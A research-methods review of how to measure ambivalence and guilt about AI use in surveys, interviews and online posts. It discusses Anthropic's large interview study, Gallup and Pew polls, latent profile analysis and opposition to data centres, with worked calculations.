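*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 models with three trained coders on texts from 14 political science papers, and finds that recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Models tend to disagree with people on the same texts that human coders disagree on. Mixed feelings are likely to produce many such texts, so a model that does well on average may still code ambivalence poorly. Running several models and reading the answers they disagree about is an inexpensive way to find coding rules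 that need rewriting.

Coders can also agree on the wrong code. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an expert judged coding by five models and three trained people without knowing who had produced it. The expert sometimes sided with a model against the shared view of the human coders. For some codes, people and models agreed moderately well, but the expert rejected both. If all the coders treat any mixture of praise and criticism as ambivalence, they will agree on the wrong code for Ruth.

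Researchers need a larger sample to check how well the model applies rare codes. If one answer in ten expresses guilt, a sample of 50 contains only about five examples. Researchers can add extra answers that the model marked as guilt, as long as they weight the results to correct for the additions. They should also check the model on answers they didn't use when writing its instructions.

### Hopes and fears in 80,508 interviews

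Anthropic's largest interview study, published in March 2026, deals directly with hopes and fears held by the same person. For one week in December 2025, the company invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did. Claude coded each interview for one main hope and every concern the person mentioned, an average of 2.3. The results can't be used to compare the number of hopes and fears, because someone who mentioned four hopes and two fears would be recorded as having one hope and two fears.

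For five pairs of benefits and harms, Claude recorded whether a person discussed each side anywhere in the interview, and whether they had experienced it or only expected it. Emotional support and emotional dependence were the most closely linked pair. People who valued the support were three times as likely to fear dependence as they would be if the two were unrelated.

That ratio is easy to misread, because most people who valued the support said nothing about dependence. In the published figures, 16% mentioned the support, 12% mentioned dependence and 22% mentioned at least one, so about 6% (16 + 12 − 22) mentioned both. That is about three times the 1.9% (0.16 × 0.12) expected if the two were unrelated, but it is still a small minority.

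The interview may have created some of these links. People described their hopes and were then asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value", which invites them to name a threat to the hope they have just described. Anthropic acknowledges the problem but argues that it would have affected all five pairs about equally, whereas the ratios ranged from 1.6 to 3.0.

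This argument is weaker than it looks, because common topics can't have high ratios. Half of the interviewees mentioned saving time, so even if everyone who complained of losing time was among them, the ratio for that pair could not exceed 2. Talkative people also mention more of everything, which links benefits to harms even when the two are unrelated. Calculating the ratio for mismatched pairs, such as emotional support and job losses, would help test this. If those ratios were nearly as high, talkativeness would be the more likely explanation.

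Some of the pairs also combine attitudes toward different objects. Teachers often reported seeing people lose the ability to think for themselves, and Anthropic presumes that they meant their students. A teacher who enjoys learning with AI but worries that her students copy from it has separate views about two different uses. The link was weakest for economic hopes and fears, where the correlation was 0.16, compared with an average of 0.25 for all five pairs, so hope and fear on that subject more often came from different people.

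Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?*, an article that draws on the study's appendix, reports a stronger link when people spoke from experience (an average correlation of 0.20) than when they speculated (0.07). The article attributes this to people discovering the drawbacks of AI by using it. That is plausible, but one interview per person can't show whether the benefits or the drawbacks appeared first.

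Anthropic also rated each person's overall sentiment from 1 to 7 and classed the 67% who scored 5 or above as positive. A regional chart shows an average of 33% with "negative" sentiment. The two figures add up to 100%, so the negative share seems to include people who scored 4, the midpoint of the scale. People with that score could be either torn or indifferent.

Interviews are also hard to code when people don't mention a topic. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), which used the same interviews, 42% of people gave no clear indication of whether AI had made them more productive. Anthropic warns that such measures depend on what people happen to mention. The same applies to guilt, which the interviewer's main questions did not ask about, so a missing guilt code would not mean that a person felt none.

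The interviewees were active Claude users who chose to take part, so the study leaves out people who refuse to use AI and most of those who have given it up. Its sponsor sells Claude, wrote the questions and supplied both the interviewer and the coder. The study is strong evidence that many users see both good and bad in AI, but it doesn't measure what share of the public does.

### What online posts cannot show

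Online posts are even harder to generalise from, because the people who write them choose to take part, and people with nothing to say about chatbots tend not to post. A forum may contain ten ambivalent people for every indifferent one even if indifferent people are the larger group in the public. Collecting a million posts instead of a thousand wouldn't correct this. Estimating how many people are ambivalent requires a representative sample.

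Posts can also hide the ambivalence of the people who write them. Someone replying to an angry thread about stolen artwork may mention only their objections to AI, then praise a coding assistant on another site under another name. A researcher who sees only one of these posts will code that person as for or against AI. Unlike an interviewer, a researcher reading old posts can't ask whether the person also has opposing feelings.

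Counting accounts instead of posts keeps one prolific writer from being counted many times, but some people have several accounts, and some accounts aren't run by a person. Chatbots may also have written part of the text. Cheng and colleagues found suspicious answers even though they had disabled copying and pasting, which most forums allow.

Forums are more useful for finding out what people feel guilty about and how they justify it. People might admit to strangers what they would never tell someone they know. Researchers can turn these confessions into answer options in a survey, then ask a representative sample how many people share them. They should paraphrase the posts instead of quoting them, because someone could find the poster's account by searching for a quoted sentence.

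## Finding ambivalent people in existing AI surveys

Several organisations have already surveyed representative samples about AI, so researchers who want to count people like Joan may not need to run their own survey. But pollsters usually publish separate percentages for use, hope and worry, which rarely show how many people combine them.

### Working out the overlap

Suppose 49% of American adults use chatbots. In Pew's June poll, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI. These two groups may contain mostly different people, so we can't conclude from these figures that about half the country uses a technology it fears.

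At one extreme, all the non-users (51%) are among the concerned, which leaves only 1% who are both users and concerned. At the other, every user is concerned, and the overlap is 49%. For any two percentages A and B:

- lowest possible overlap = A + B − 100, or 0 if that is negative
- highest possible overlap = the smaller of A and B

If use and concern were unrelated, about 25% of people (0.49 × 0.52) would both use AI and be concerned about it, but there is no good reason to assume they are unrelated.

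Even the exact overlap would not measure the share of ambivalent people. It would include people who use a chatbot only because their employer insists, and people like Tom, who enjoy their own use but worry about the country. It would also leave out torn users who told Pew they were equally concerned and excited. Finding ambivalent people requires respondent-level data, a file with one row for each person's answers.

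The limits are sometimes narrow enough to be useful without such a file. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults that asked separately how risky and how beneficial AI would be for society. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Answers counted | Risky | Beneficial | Both |
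|---|---|---|---|
| Top two answers | 48.6% | 25.5% | 0% to 25.5% |
| "Somewhat" or higher | 85.6% | 75.0% | 60.6% to 75.0% |

At least six in ten respondents therefore saw both some risk and some benefit in the same thing. The share who saw a lot of both could be anywhere from zero to a quarter.

Eom and colleagues use the word "ambivalence" differently. They infer widespread ambivalence from the many people who called AI "somewhat beneficial", the middle answer on a scale from no benefit to great benefit. But that answer indicates a moderately positive evaluation, and only the person's answer about risk can show whether they also have a negative one.

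### Countries are not people

The same error is easy to make with countries. Between April and July 2026, Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries for Microsoft, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) lists the exceptions as the United States, Egypt and Palestine. People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West".

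It is tempting to read this as a finding about people, either that using AI makes them worry or that the typical Western user is torn. Statisticians call this kind of inference the ecological fallacy. Two invented countries show how it goes wrong:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 50% | 20% |
| Worried, among daily users | 60% | 30% |
| Worried, among everyone else | 80% | 50% |
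| Worried, whole country | 70% | 46% |

Country A has more users and more worry, yet in both countries daily users worry less than other people.

Gallup's data seem to follow this pattern. Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote up the study, told Gault that frequent users tend to trust AI more and worry about it less. He added that the survey can't show whether using AI reassures people or whether relaxed people use it more. Even so, Begeek reports that 68% of daily users in the United States were worried, only slightly below the 74% of Americans overall.

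The 68% figure is more useful for studying ambivalence than a national average because it combines two answers from the same people. Similarly, in Canada, 29% of respondents used AI daily, and more than half of those users had fears about it. More than 14% of respondents were therefore worried daily users, though some of them may see nothing good in AI.

Even among countries, Singapore is an exception to the paradox. It had the highest share of daily users, at 46%, and more than 80% of Singaporeans who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. Press accounts of the study are also hard to reconcile. Gault reports a median share of daily users of 43% across countries, which seems too high if the maximum is 46% and China, a country of heavy users, has only 35%.

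Gallup's questions would allow a better analysis than the published averages do. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes test interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Gallup had planned to ask whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried, but many interviewees resisted the choice. One Indian woman said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Gallup replaced the question with a separate yes/no question for each feeling, such as happy, sad or worried.

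A researcher could use the respondent-level file to count everyone who reported both a pleasant feeling and worry. Like YouGov's checklist, that count would not measure how strong the feelings are. It would also include people like the British interviewee who worried more about jobs for people early in their careers than about their own future.

### What the main datasets allow

Six resources come up often in discussions of public attitudes to AI, and researchers can use them for different things. Eurobarometer is the European Union's regular survey of its residents, and the World Values Survey asks people in many countries about their beliefs and priorities. AI SHARE is a database of survey questions, which Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) describe in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* The Tübingen panel is a series of six surveys by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a German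 research institute.

| Dataset | Access | Sample | Suitable items | Same people again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew American Trends Panel, February 2026 | Pew usually releases files free, after a delay | US adults, probability sample | Chatbot use and enjoyment; AI's expected impact on oneself and society | Yes, but the questions change |
| Gallup World Poll, 2026 | Mostly by subscription | About 1,000 people per country; 37 countries so far, 140 planned | Yes/no questions on separate feelings; use; trust | No |
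| Eurobarometer | Free from the GESIS archive | Usually about 1,000 people per EU country | Vary from survey to survey | No |
| World Values Survey, Wave 8 | Provisional data in October 2026 | 40,960 people in 24 country samples | One question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity | No |
| AI SHARE | Not yet public in January 2025 | No respondents; about 1,800 questions from 218 studies | Wordings to reuse | No |
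| Tübingen panel | Open data promised on publication | Americans on Prolific who use AI or are open to it | Use; usefulness from 0 to 100; credibility | Yes, six surveys |

Pew Research Center's February survey, *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), is the best starting point for the American public. It asks chatbot users how much they enjoy using chatbots, from "not at all" to "a great deal", and asks everyone how they expect AI to affect them personally over the next 20 years. A researcher could count the people who enjoy chatbots a great deal but expect a very negative impact. These people clearly have mixed views, but the two items are not quite a pair of split questions, because one is about a product people use now and the other is about the effect of AI over decades.

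Pew also ran an international survey in 2026, which Lippert (2026) reports in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*. It is easy to confuse with Gallup's study because both covered 37 countries.

AI SHARE contains survey questions but no answers, so researchers can't use it to identify ambivalent people, although its developers may add raw data later. Researchers can use it to find good existing questions instead of writing new ones. The questions date from 2014 to 2023, so many are older than ChatGPT. Dreksler and colleagues found that the vast majority concern what people believe about AI, so researchers are unlikely to find many tested questions on guilt.

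The Tübingen panel could show whether individuals stay ambivalent between surveys. Its final questionnaire, *AI Trends_Wave6*, went to people who had taken part in all five earlier surveys and excluded anyone who neither used AI nor was open to using it. A participant who gave up AI for good after months of mixed feelings would therefore be missing from the last survey. Analysts should compare the first answers of people who stayed with those of people who dropped out.

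### How latent profile analysis works

A table of the combinations of answers is enough for one pair of split questions. Latent profile analysis helps when there are more ratings than a table can show. It assumes that the sample is a mixture of a few groups, each with its own average on every rating, and estimates those averages.

Song, Hu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Positive or Negative*, applied it to 379 first-year business students in China, whom they surveyed in April and May 2026. The analysis goes as follows:

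1. Choose the ratings. Song and colleagues used six: how humanlike, adaptable and good AI seems, anxiety about keeping up with it, fear that it threatens one's career, and confidence in using it creatively.
2. Standardise the ratings, so that 0 is the sample average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.
3. Pick a number of groups and let the software guess their sizes and averages.
4. Calculate each person's probability of belonging to each group.
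5. Recalculate the sizes and averages from those probabilities, and repeat steps 4 and 5 until the results stop changing.
6. Start again from many other guesses, because the software can get stuck on a poor solution. Song and colleagues used 7,000 starting points.
7. Repeat everything with different numbers of groups and compare the results.

To illustrate step 4 with invented figures, suppose an analysis of chatbot users has found three groups. Ratings run from 0 to 6, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group.

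| Group | Share | Average positive rating | Average negative rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Indifferent | 30% | 2 | 2 |
| Ambivalent | 10% | 5 | 5 |

For a person with ratings P and N, each group gets a weight:

weight = group's share × e^(−[(P − average P)² + (N − average N)²] ÷ 2)

Someone who answers 5 and 3 has a weight of 0.081 for the enthusiastic group, 0.002 for the indifferent group and 0.014 for the ambivalent group. Dividing each weight by their total gives probabilities of 84%, 2% and 14%. This person is equally far from the enthusiastic and ambivalent averages, but the enthusiastic group is more probable because it is six times as large. Joan, with ratings of 6 and 5, has a probability above 99% of belonging to the ambivalent group.

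If the researcher simply puts everyone in their most likely group, the person who answered 5 and 3 becomes an enthusiast and their doubts vanish from the results. Song and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty when they compared their groups on other measures. They settled on four:

| Group | Share | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Positive Empowerment | 19.2% | AI seems capable; high confidence; little anxiety or fear |
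| Anxious Acceptance | 37.5% | Roughly average views of AI and confidence; more anxiety and fear than average |
| Low-Perception Detached | 37.2% | Below average on all six ratings |
| High-Perception High-Vigilance | 6.1% | Far above average on all six ratings |

### Choosing the number of groups

A model with more groups always fits the data at least as well, so researchers need a way to tell when another group is not worth adding. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower is better:

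BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + number of estimated values × ln(sample size)

The log-likelihood measures how well the model fits. In the Chinese study, each extra group added seven values to estimate (six averages and a group size), so the penalty for adding a group was 7 × ln(379), or about 42.

The BIC was lowest with seven groups, and two related criteria kept improving up to eight. The Lo-Mendell-Rubin test, which checks whether a model fits better than one with one fewer group, supported a fourth group (p = 0.035) but not a fifth (p = 0.376). Another test supported adding a group at every step. Song and colleagues kept four, partly because the larger models added ever smaller groups without revealing a new pattern. This is sensible, but it means the share of people in each group depends on judgement as well as data.

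The model can also produce groups when people differ only in degree. It assumed that ratings were uncorrelated within each group, but the students' three ratings of AI's capability correlated at 0.56 to 0.68 across the sample. A model with that assumption can account for such correlations only by creating some groups that are high on everything and others that are low on everything, and two of the four groups fit that description.

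Agreement bias could have the same effect, because all the sample items that Song and colleagues quote are statements to agree with. The 6.1% group also rated its career preparation and job prospects highly. Students who habitually agree would do this, but so would ambitious students who take AI seriously. The researchers removed students who gave long runs of identical answers, but this catches only extreme cases.

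They also removed eight students whose combinations of ratings were statistically unusual. This is standard practice and would hardly affect a group of 140, but the 6.1% group had only 23 students, and strongly torn people are more likely than most to give unusual combinations of ratings. Researchers looking for ambivalence should run the analysis with and without these outliers.

### Torn people and people who tick the middle

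A group's name can make its members sound more ambivalent than they are. Students in the "Anxious Acceptance" group were more anxious than the sample average, but if most students felt little anxiety, these students may have felt little too. Adding this group to the 6.1% would suggest that 44% of students are ambivalent, although the group's views of AI were only about average. The original, unstandardised ratings show whether a group is high on both sides or close to the middle on both.

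The ratings also need checking, because someone can think AI is highly capable and dread it for that reason. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and treat confidence in using AI creatively as the clearest positive rating, but that confidence is partly a belief about oneself.

Latent class analysis is a related method that makes middle answers easier to spot. It gives each group a probability of choosing each answer instead of an average rating. Armagan-Bogatekin (2026), in *Heterogeneity in AI attitudes, anxiety, and acceptance among psychology students*, used it on answers from 286 psychology students and psychotherapy trainees in Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Their general attitudes to AI fell into four groups:

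- Uniformly Moderate Responders, who mostly gave middle answers (37.3%)
- Ambivalent Evaluators, who saw AI's potential but worried about risk and over-reliance (8.8%)
- a Negative/Resistant Group (12%)
- Mixed Low-to-Moderate Responders (41.9%)

This analysis separates people who see both sides from people who choose the middle answer. But the size of the moderate group is doubtful, because Armagan-Bogatekin coded missing answers as 3, the middle of a five-point scale. The researchers who collected the data based their main analysis on the 206 people who finished the key questions and met the attention-check criteria. Armagan-Bogatekin included 80 more people, so some of the roughly 107 "moderate" people may have stopped answering.

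The ambivalent group also has only about 25 people. The published fit statistics imply that the model estimated 99 values, 24 of them to describe this group alone, from 286 respondents. Even if the model classified everyone correctly, the margin of error on the group's 8.8% share would be about 3 percentage points.

Some groups mix the two kinds of people by definition. Armagan-Bogatekin describes a 2024 study by Shum and Lau of middle-aged and older adults in Hong Kong, in which the largest group was "indecisive or ambivalent". Other researchers describing the same study call this group only "indecisive". Asking people how torn they feel would help. If the supposedly ambivalent group feels no more torn than the moderate one, its name is probably wrong.

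### Groups formed without asking about AI

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) grouped World Values Survey respondents by their values and social position, then compared whether each group thought AI was good or bad for humanity. It left attitudes toward AI out of the grouping, because groups formed from answers about AI are bound to differ in their views of it.

The study found eleven groups, in which the share with a favourable view of AI ranged from 49.1% to 62.2%. Most of the disagreement was between people in the same group. If the public consisted of pro-AI and anti-AI camps with different values, the groups should have differed much more.

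Flanders and Nungsari also built statistical models to predict people's views of AI, first using all the countries together and then each country separately. They also left out one country at a time and tested a model built from the others on it, to see whether the common pattern held there. General optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor overall and among the leading predictors in every country. Other values predicted different views in different groups. A preference for secular reasoning was associated with a favourable view of AI among "secular moderate pluralists", but there were signs of the opposite among "institution-trusting civic joiners".

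None of this shows how many people are ambivalent, because the survey's only AI question asks for a single overall judgement.

### Why the shares do not describe the public

The shares of ambivalent people among the Chinese students (6.1%) and the trainees (8.8%) are probably similar by coincidence, so they are weak evidence that between 5% and 10% of people in general are ambivalent about AI. The Chinese students were all in business administration, three-quarters were women, and they joined through their university's WeChat groups. The trainees joined through social media, university emails and Prolific between October 2022 and January 2023, so many may have answered before ChatGPT came out or within weeks of its release.

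The two studies also asked different questions, and how each one grouped a respondent depended on who else was in its sample. A moderately worried student could count as highly anxious among enthusiasts and as relaxed among sceptics. Weighting can correct for a sample with too many women, but it cannot make business students' answers represent those of retired workers.

Estimating the share of the public that is ambivalent requires a probability sample and split questions about one attitude object. If researchers plan to use latent profile analysis, the sample should be large enough to divide randomly into halves. In a survey of 4,000 people, a group of 8% would have about 160 members in each half. Researchers can report the ambivalent group's share with some confidence if a similar group appears in both halves, but a group that appears in only one may be due to chance.

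## What ambivalence and guilt predict about adoption and backlash

Counting the people who feel torn about using AI is more useful if it helps predict what they will do. Joan could give up her chatbot, tell Peter she uses it, or sign a petition against a data centre outside town. She could also keep using the chatbot and sign the petition, so researchers should measure four outcomes separately.

| Outcome | Whom to study | What to record |
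|---|---|---|
| Starting to use AI | Non-users | Whether they have used it by the next survey |
| Continuing | Users, including those who later quit | Days of use in the following months |
| Disclosing use | People who share work they made with AI | Whether they credit the AI when they have the chance |
| Opposing AI publicly | Everyone | Petitions signed, meetings attended, comments sent to planners |

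Many studies measure people's intentions rather than their behaviour, and people who intend to stop using AI may not do so. For example, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Risk perception and generative AI discontinuance intention*, analysed 426 questionnaires about perceived risks and people's intention to stop using AI.

### What ambivalence predicts outside AI

Ambivalence may make people do less of something, or it may make their overall attitude a poorer guide to what they do. *Felt Ambivalence Weakens the Attitude–Intention Pathway for Regular Leisure-Time Physical Activity* tested both possibilities by surveying Chinese adolescents about exercise three times. Those who felt more torn at the first survey did not have significantly weaker intentions to exercise at the second, but their attitudes predicted their intentions less well. A one-point rise in attitude went with a rise in later intention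 of about 0.67 among adolescents with low ambivalence and 0.49 among those with high ambivalence.

If AI follows the same pattern, a survey of attitudes would predict Tom's future use better than Joan's, because he enjoys his chatbot without reservation. This would not mean that Joan will use hers less.

*Betwixt and between*, a systematic review of research on environmental behaviour, also found that ambivalence mostly weakens the link between attitudes and behaviour. In addition, feeling torn about a green habit can stop people from adopting it, while feeling torn about a harmful one can motivate them to change. By analogy, ambivalence might keep some people from starting to use AI and lead others to quit. But Locke and Braun's work on ambivalence scores suggests a simpler explanation. Most people with a habit see more good than bad in it, so their ambivalence score may mainly measure how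 much they dislike it.

*Cognitive-Affective Inconsistency and Ambivalence* raises another doubt, about whether ambivalence itself weakens the link between attitudes and behaviour. It reports three studies of diet, smoking and physical activity that measured attitudes first and behaviour later, the largest with 4,933 adolescents. When the researchers analysed ambivalence alone, it weakened the link, but it no longer did once they accounted for cognitive-affective inconsistency, a gap between what people think of something and how they feel about it. For example, someone might think a chatbot is useful and still hate using it. A study of AI use should therefore ask separately how useful people find the tools and how they feel when using them.

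### Whether perceived knowledge matters

Stapels and Eyssel cite what they describe as a meta-analysis by Wallace and colleagues (2019), whose findings would limit these effects. It found that ambivalent attitudes predicted behaviour less well than one-sided ones only among people who thought they knew a lot about the subject. Among people who thought they knew little, both kinds predicted behaviour equally well.

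No study appears to have tested this for AI. Stapels and Eyssel expect ambivalent people to avoid robots or put off decisions about them, but their experiment did not measure behaviour. A test would need each person's overall attitude to using AI (A), felt ambivalence (F), perceived knowledge (K) and use in the following month (U):

U = b0 + b1A + b2F + b3K + b4(A × F) + b5(A × K) + b6(F × K) + b7(A × F × K) + error

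If Wallace's finding holds for AI, b7 should be negative, meaning that ambivalence weakens the link between attitude and use more among people who think they know more. The invented figures below show this pattern. Each is the number of extra days of use per month that goes with an attitude one point more favorable.

| | Little felt ambivalence | Strong felt ambivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks they know little about AI | 1 | 1 |
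| Thinks they know a lot about AI | 3 | 1.5 |

When almost all students have tried AI, attitudes can hardly predict which of them will start using it, so how often they use it is a better outcome than whether they have ever tried it. Contractor and Reyes surveyed students at an American college, who could describe in their own words what had influenced their use of AI. Among those whose comments were negative overall, between 83% and 92% had used AI at some point, compared with nearly 100% of those whose comments were positive. The gap was wider for use during the semester, at 69–85% against 87–100%.

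These figures don't show what torn students did, because each sentiment score combines the positive and negative parts of a comment. Only 48.4% of respondents answered the question, and they may have had stronger views than the rest.

### Guilt and how much people use AI

Cipriani and colleagues found that people with higher guilt and impostor scores on SAG-AI used AI less often, while people with higher shame scores used it more. *Guilt In the Use of Generative AI By University Students* (Dodson and Henniger, 2026) also reports a negative correlation between guilt and using AI for schoolwork at a university in Tennessee.

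The result for shame is surprising, since people who feel guilty about using AI also tend to feel ashamed of it. It could be a side effect of the statistics. When a regression includes both emotions, the coefficient for shame compares people who feel equally guilty. Suppose guilt correlates with use at −0.3, shame does not correlate with use at all, and the two emotions correlate at 0.63, the figure from the British test of the scale. The standardised coefficients would be:

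guilt: −0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.63²) = −0.50

shame: (0.63 × 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.63²) = 0.31

Shame would seem to go with heavier use even though ashamed people used AI no more than anyone else. Researchers should report the simple correlations alongside the regression so that readers can check for this.

Shame may also actually be more common among heavy users, because relying on AI gives them more occasions to feel inadequate. *NoAIphobia* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey by Junga Kim, Chunsik Lee and Joon Soo Lim of 393 American college students who used AI for schoolwork. The more students depended on AI, the more they feared that others would see them as lazy or as cheats. Students with this fear were less inclined to keep using AI. Dependent students also tended to be anxious about losing access to AI, and students with that anxiety were more inclined to keep using it. Fear of judgement is not the same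 as shame, but the survey shows how a heavy user could have reasons both to stop and to continue.

### Why guilty people might use AI less

In experiments by Givi and colleagues, imagining sending a message written by AI made people feel guilty. Yet surveys find that the heaviest users of AI feel the least guilty, when the experiments alone would suggest they feel the most. There are at least three possible reasons for this.

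Guilt may deter people from using AI. In the interview *Chat or Cheat?*, Silvia Ortiz-Bonnin and Joanna Blahopoulou explain that students who care about academic honesty tend to see ChatGPT as risky and therefore use it less. Guilt could explain this, but students who call ChatGPT risky may just be afraid of getting caught.

Using AI may instead reduce guilt over time. Aal and colleagues describe how their initial guilt and reluctance gave way to empowerment during a year of using AI. They recommend AI literacy, including learning to write good prompts and evaluate the answers, as a way to make this change. If they are right, training may reduce guilt more than use alone does. But they describe only their own experience, so we can't tell how they would have felt after a year without AI.

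People who feel guilty about using AI may also quit, leaving mostly users who feel little guilt. Suppose 50 users rate their guilt at 4 and another 50 rate it at 1, so the average is 2.5. If 30 of the guiltier users and 5 of the others quit, a survey of current users would cover only the remaining 65 and find an average of 1.9, although nobody's feelings had changed.

Guilt might also have no effect on use. Dodson and Henniger found that students with more concerns about AI felt guiltier about using it. Those concerns could both cause the guilt and keep students away from AI. If so, relieving the guilt would not lead them to use AI more.

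### A panel and an experiment that could decide

A panel study, which surveys the same people repeatedly, could separate these explanations. It should start with non-users and new users, ask about guilt and AI use every month for a year, and keep surveying people who stop using AI. The guilt question should be about the same imagined task each time, such as sending a thank-you letter written by AI.

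| Explanation | What the panel should find |
|---|---|
| Guilt deters use | People use AI less after months when they felt guiltier than they usually do |
| Use wears guilt away | People feel less guilty after months when they used AI more than they usually do |
| Guilty people quit | Guiltier users quit more often, and guilt stays the same among those who continue |
| Concern causes both | Guilt no longer predicts later use once the analysis includes concern about AI |

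Comparing people with their own usual level matters because permanent differences between people, such as a strict upbringing, could make someone both feel guilty about using AI and be reluctant to use it. More than one explanation may be true, since guilt could keep some people from starting and fade in those who start anyway.

Even a panel can't rule out that an outside event changed both guilt and use. If a university announces that students may use AI, guilt may fall and use may rise in the same month without either causing the other. Researchers could avoid this problem with an experiment that gives a random half of a group of non-users a free chatbot subscription and a weekly suggestion for using it, then measures everyone's guilt three months later.

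Suppose 70% of people offered a subscription use AI, compared with 20% of people not offered one, and average guilt is 0.3 points lower in the group offered it. The offer led an extra 50% of that group to use AI, so the estimated average effect on those people is −0.3 ÷ 0.5, or −0.6 points. This calculation assumes that the offer affected guilt only by getting people to use AI. The offer might also have suggested that researchers approve of AI, so a third group could receive that message without the subscription.

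To test whether guilt deters people from using AI, researchers would have to change how guilty people feel and measure whether their use changes. They could ask people to write to volunteers and tell a random half of the writers that the volunteers don't mind AI-written letters. These writers should feel less guilty and, if guilt deters use, should use AI more. They might also be less afraid of judgement, so the researchers would need to measure both feelings.

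### Guilt and disclosure

Guilt may encourage people to disclose their AI use, while shame may discourage them. If Joan feels guilty about misleading Peter, she can make amends by telling him, but if she is ashamed of needing help, telling him would expose what she is ashamed of.

People may also fail to disclose their AI use without feeling either emotion. *Generative artificial intelligence in higher education*, a study of undergraduates at a large Singaporean university, found that seeing no need to declare AI use was a stronger reason for not disclosing it than wanting to conceal it. Students who thought of AI as a personal thinking tool were also less likely to disclose using it.

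Students in fields such as the humanities and sciences expressed more ethical discomfort than those in engineering and business. Thinking of AI as a personal tool lowered disclosure especially in the fields with more discomfort, so discomfort alone does not seem to make students open about using AI.

In the survey by Kim and colleagues, dependence on AI was more closely linked to fear of judgement among students who worried more about academic integrity. If that fear leads students to hide their AI use, some of the most conscientious may also be among the most likely to do so. This is speculation, since no study appears to have checked whether guilt scores predict who discloses their use.

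### Opposition to data centres

The clearest public resistance to AI concerns data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. According to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71% of American adults would oppose building one in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Gallup conducted the poll from 2 to 18 March 2026 and published it in May.

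A survey in February and March by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 49% of people opposed a data centre, while 21% supported one. Most of the difference from Gallup's poll probably arises because Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed it. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed, almost the same as in Gallup's poll.

Opposition then grew. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61% were opposed and 14% supportive in June and July, so 81% of those who took a side were against. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, describes a similar change between two Pew surveys:

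| Share calling data centres mostly bad for… | January 2026 | July–August 2026 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life in the neighbourhood | 30% | 49% | 19 |
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 |
| Household energy bills | 38% | 50% | 12 |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 |
| Tax income for the area | 12% | 21% | 9 |

People can oppose a data centre without opposing AI. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned resource use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share costs, such as higher utility bills. Concerns about AI itself were less common.

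Opposition to data centres increased greatly between the spring and summer, but opinions of AI did not change along with it. In the Annenberg surveys, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country was 42% in the spring and 39% in the summer, a difference that was not statistically significant. Data-centre polls would therefore have been a misleading measure of hostility to AI over those months.

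### Do people resent the companies more than the tools?

An article in MIT Technology Review argues that people are frustrated less with AI than with companies' relentless efforts to push it into every part of life. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the article, lists the evidence that people want the tools. For example, ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, and a quarter of American adults use a chatbot every day.

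However, high use is weak evidence that people like AI. In the student survey by Kim and colleagues, fear of falling behind classmates predicted dependence on AI better than the wish to save time or produce better work. People can feel pressure to use a tool from their classmates or employer as well as from the company that sells it.

There is better evidence that people distrust the companies. The Next Web (2026) reports that 59% of adults in Pew's February survey lacked confidence in companies to handle AI responsibly, and 40% expected AI to make society worse. But people can distrust a company for reasons other than its marketing, such as how it handles personal data.

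Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested two messages. One accepted more data centres as long as tech companies "pay their fair share", and favourable responses to it exceeded unfavourable ones by 44 percentage points. The other called for slowing or stopping construction, and its margin was only 4 points. The gap suggests that people prefer conditions to a halt. It doesn't show whether they resent the companies more than the technology, because the less popular message also criticised the industry, complaining that data centres "make tech billionaires even richer".

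For data centres, local drawbacks explain the evidence better than resentment of companies for pushing AI. The resentment argument may fit unwanted AI features better, such as a writing assistant that opens whenever someone starts an email. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same assistant. For a random half, it would stay off until they turned it on, while for the rest it would start automatically and be hard to remove. Participants would then rate the good and bad sides of the assistant and of the company separately. If the argument is right, the automatic version should harm opinions of the company more than opinions of the assistant. No study appears to have tried this.

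### Torn users or firm opponents

The Annenberg Public Policy Center survey shows how opposition varies with AI use. In the table, the share of light users and the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

| AI use in the past month | Share of adults | Expect AI to affect the country negatively | Oppose a local data centre | Share of all opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 54% | 64% | 22% |
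| Light | 45% | 40% | 60% | 44% |
| Heavy | 34% | 29% | 60% | 34% |

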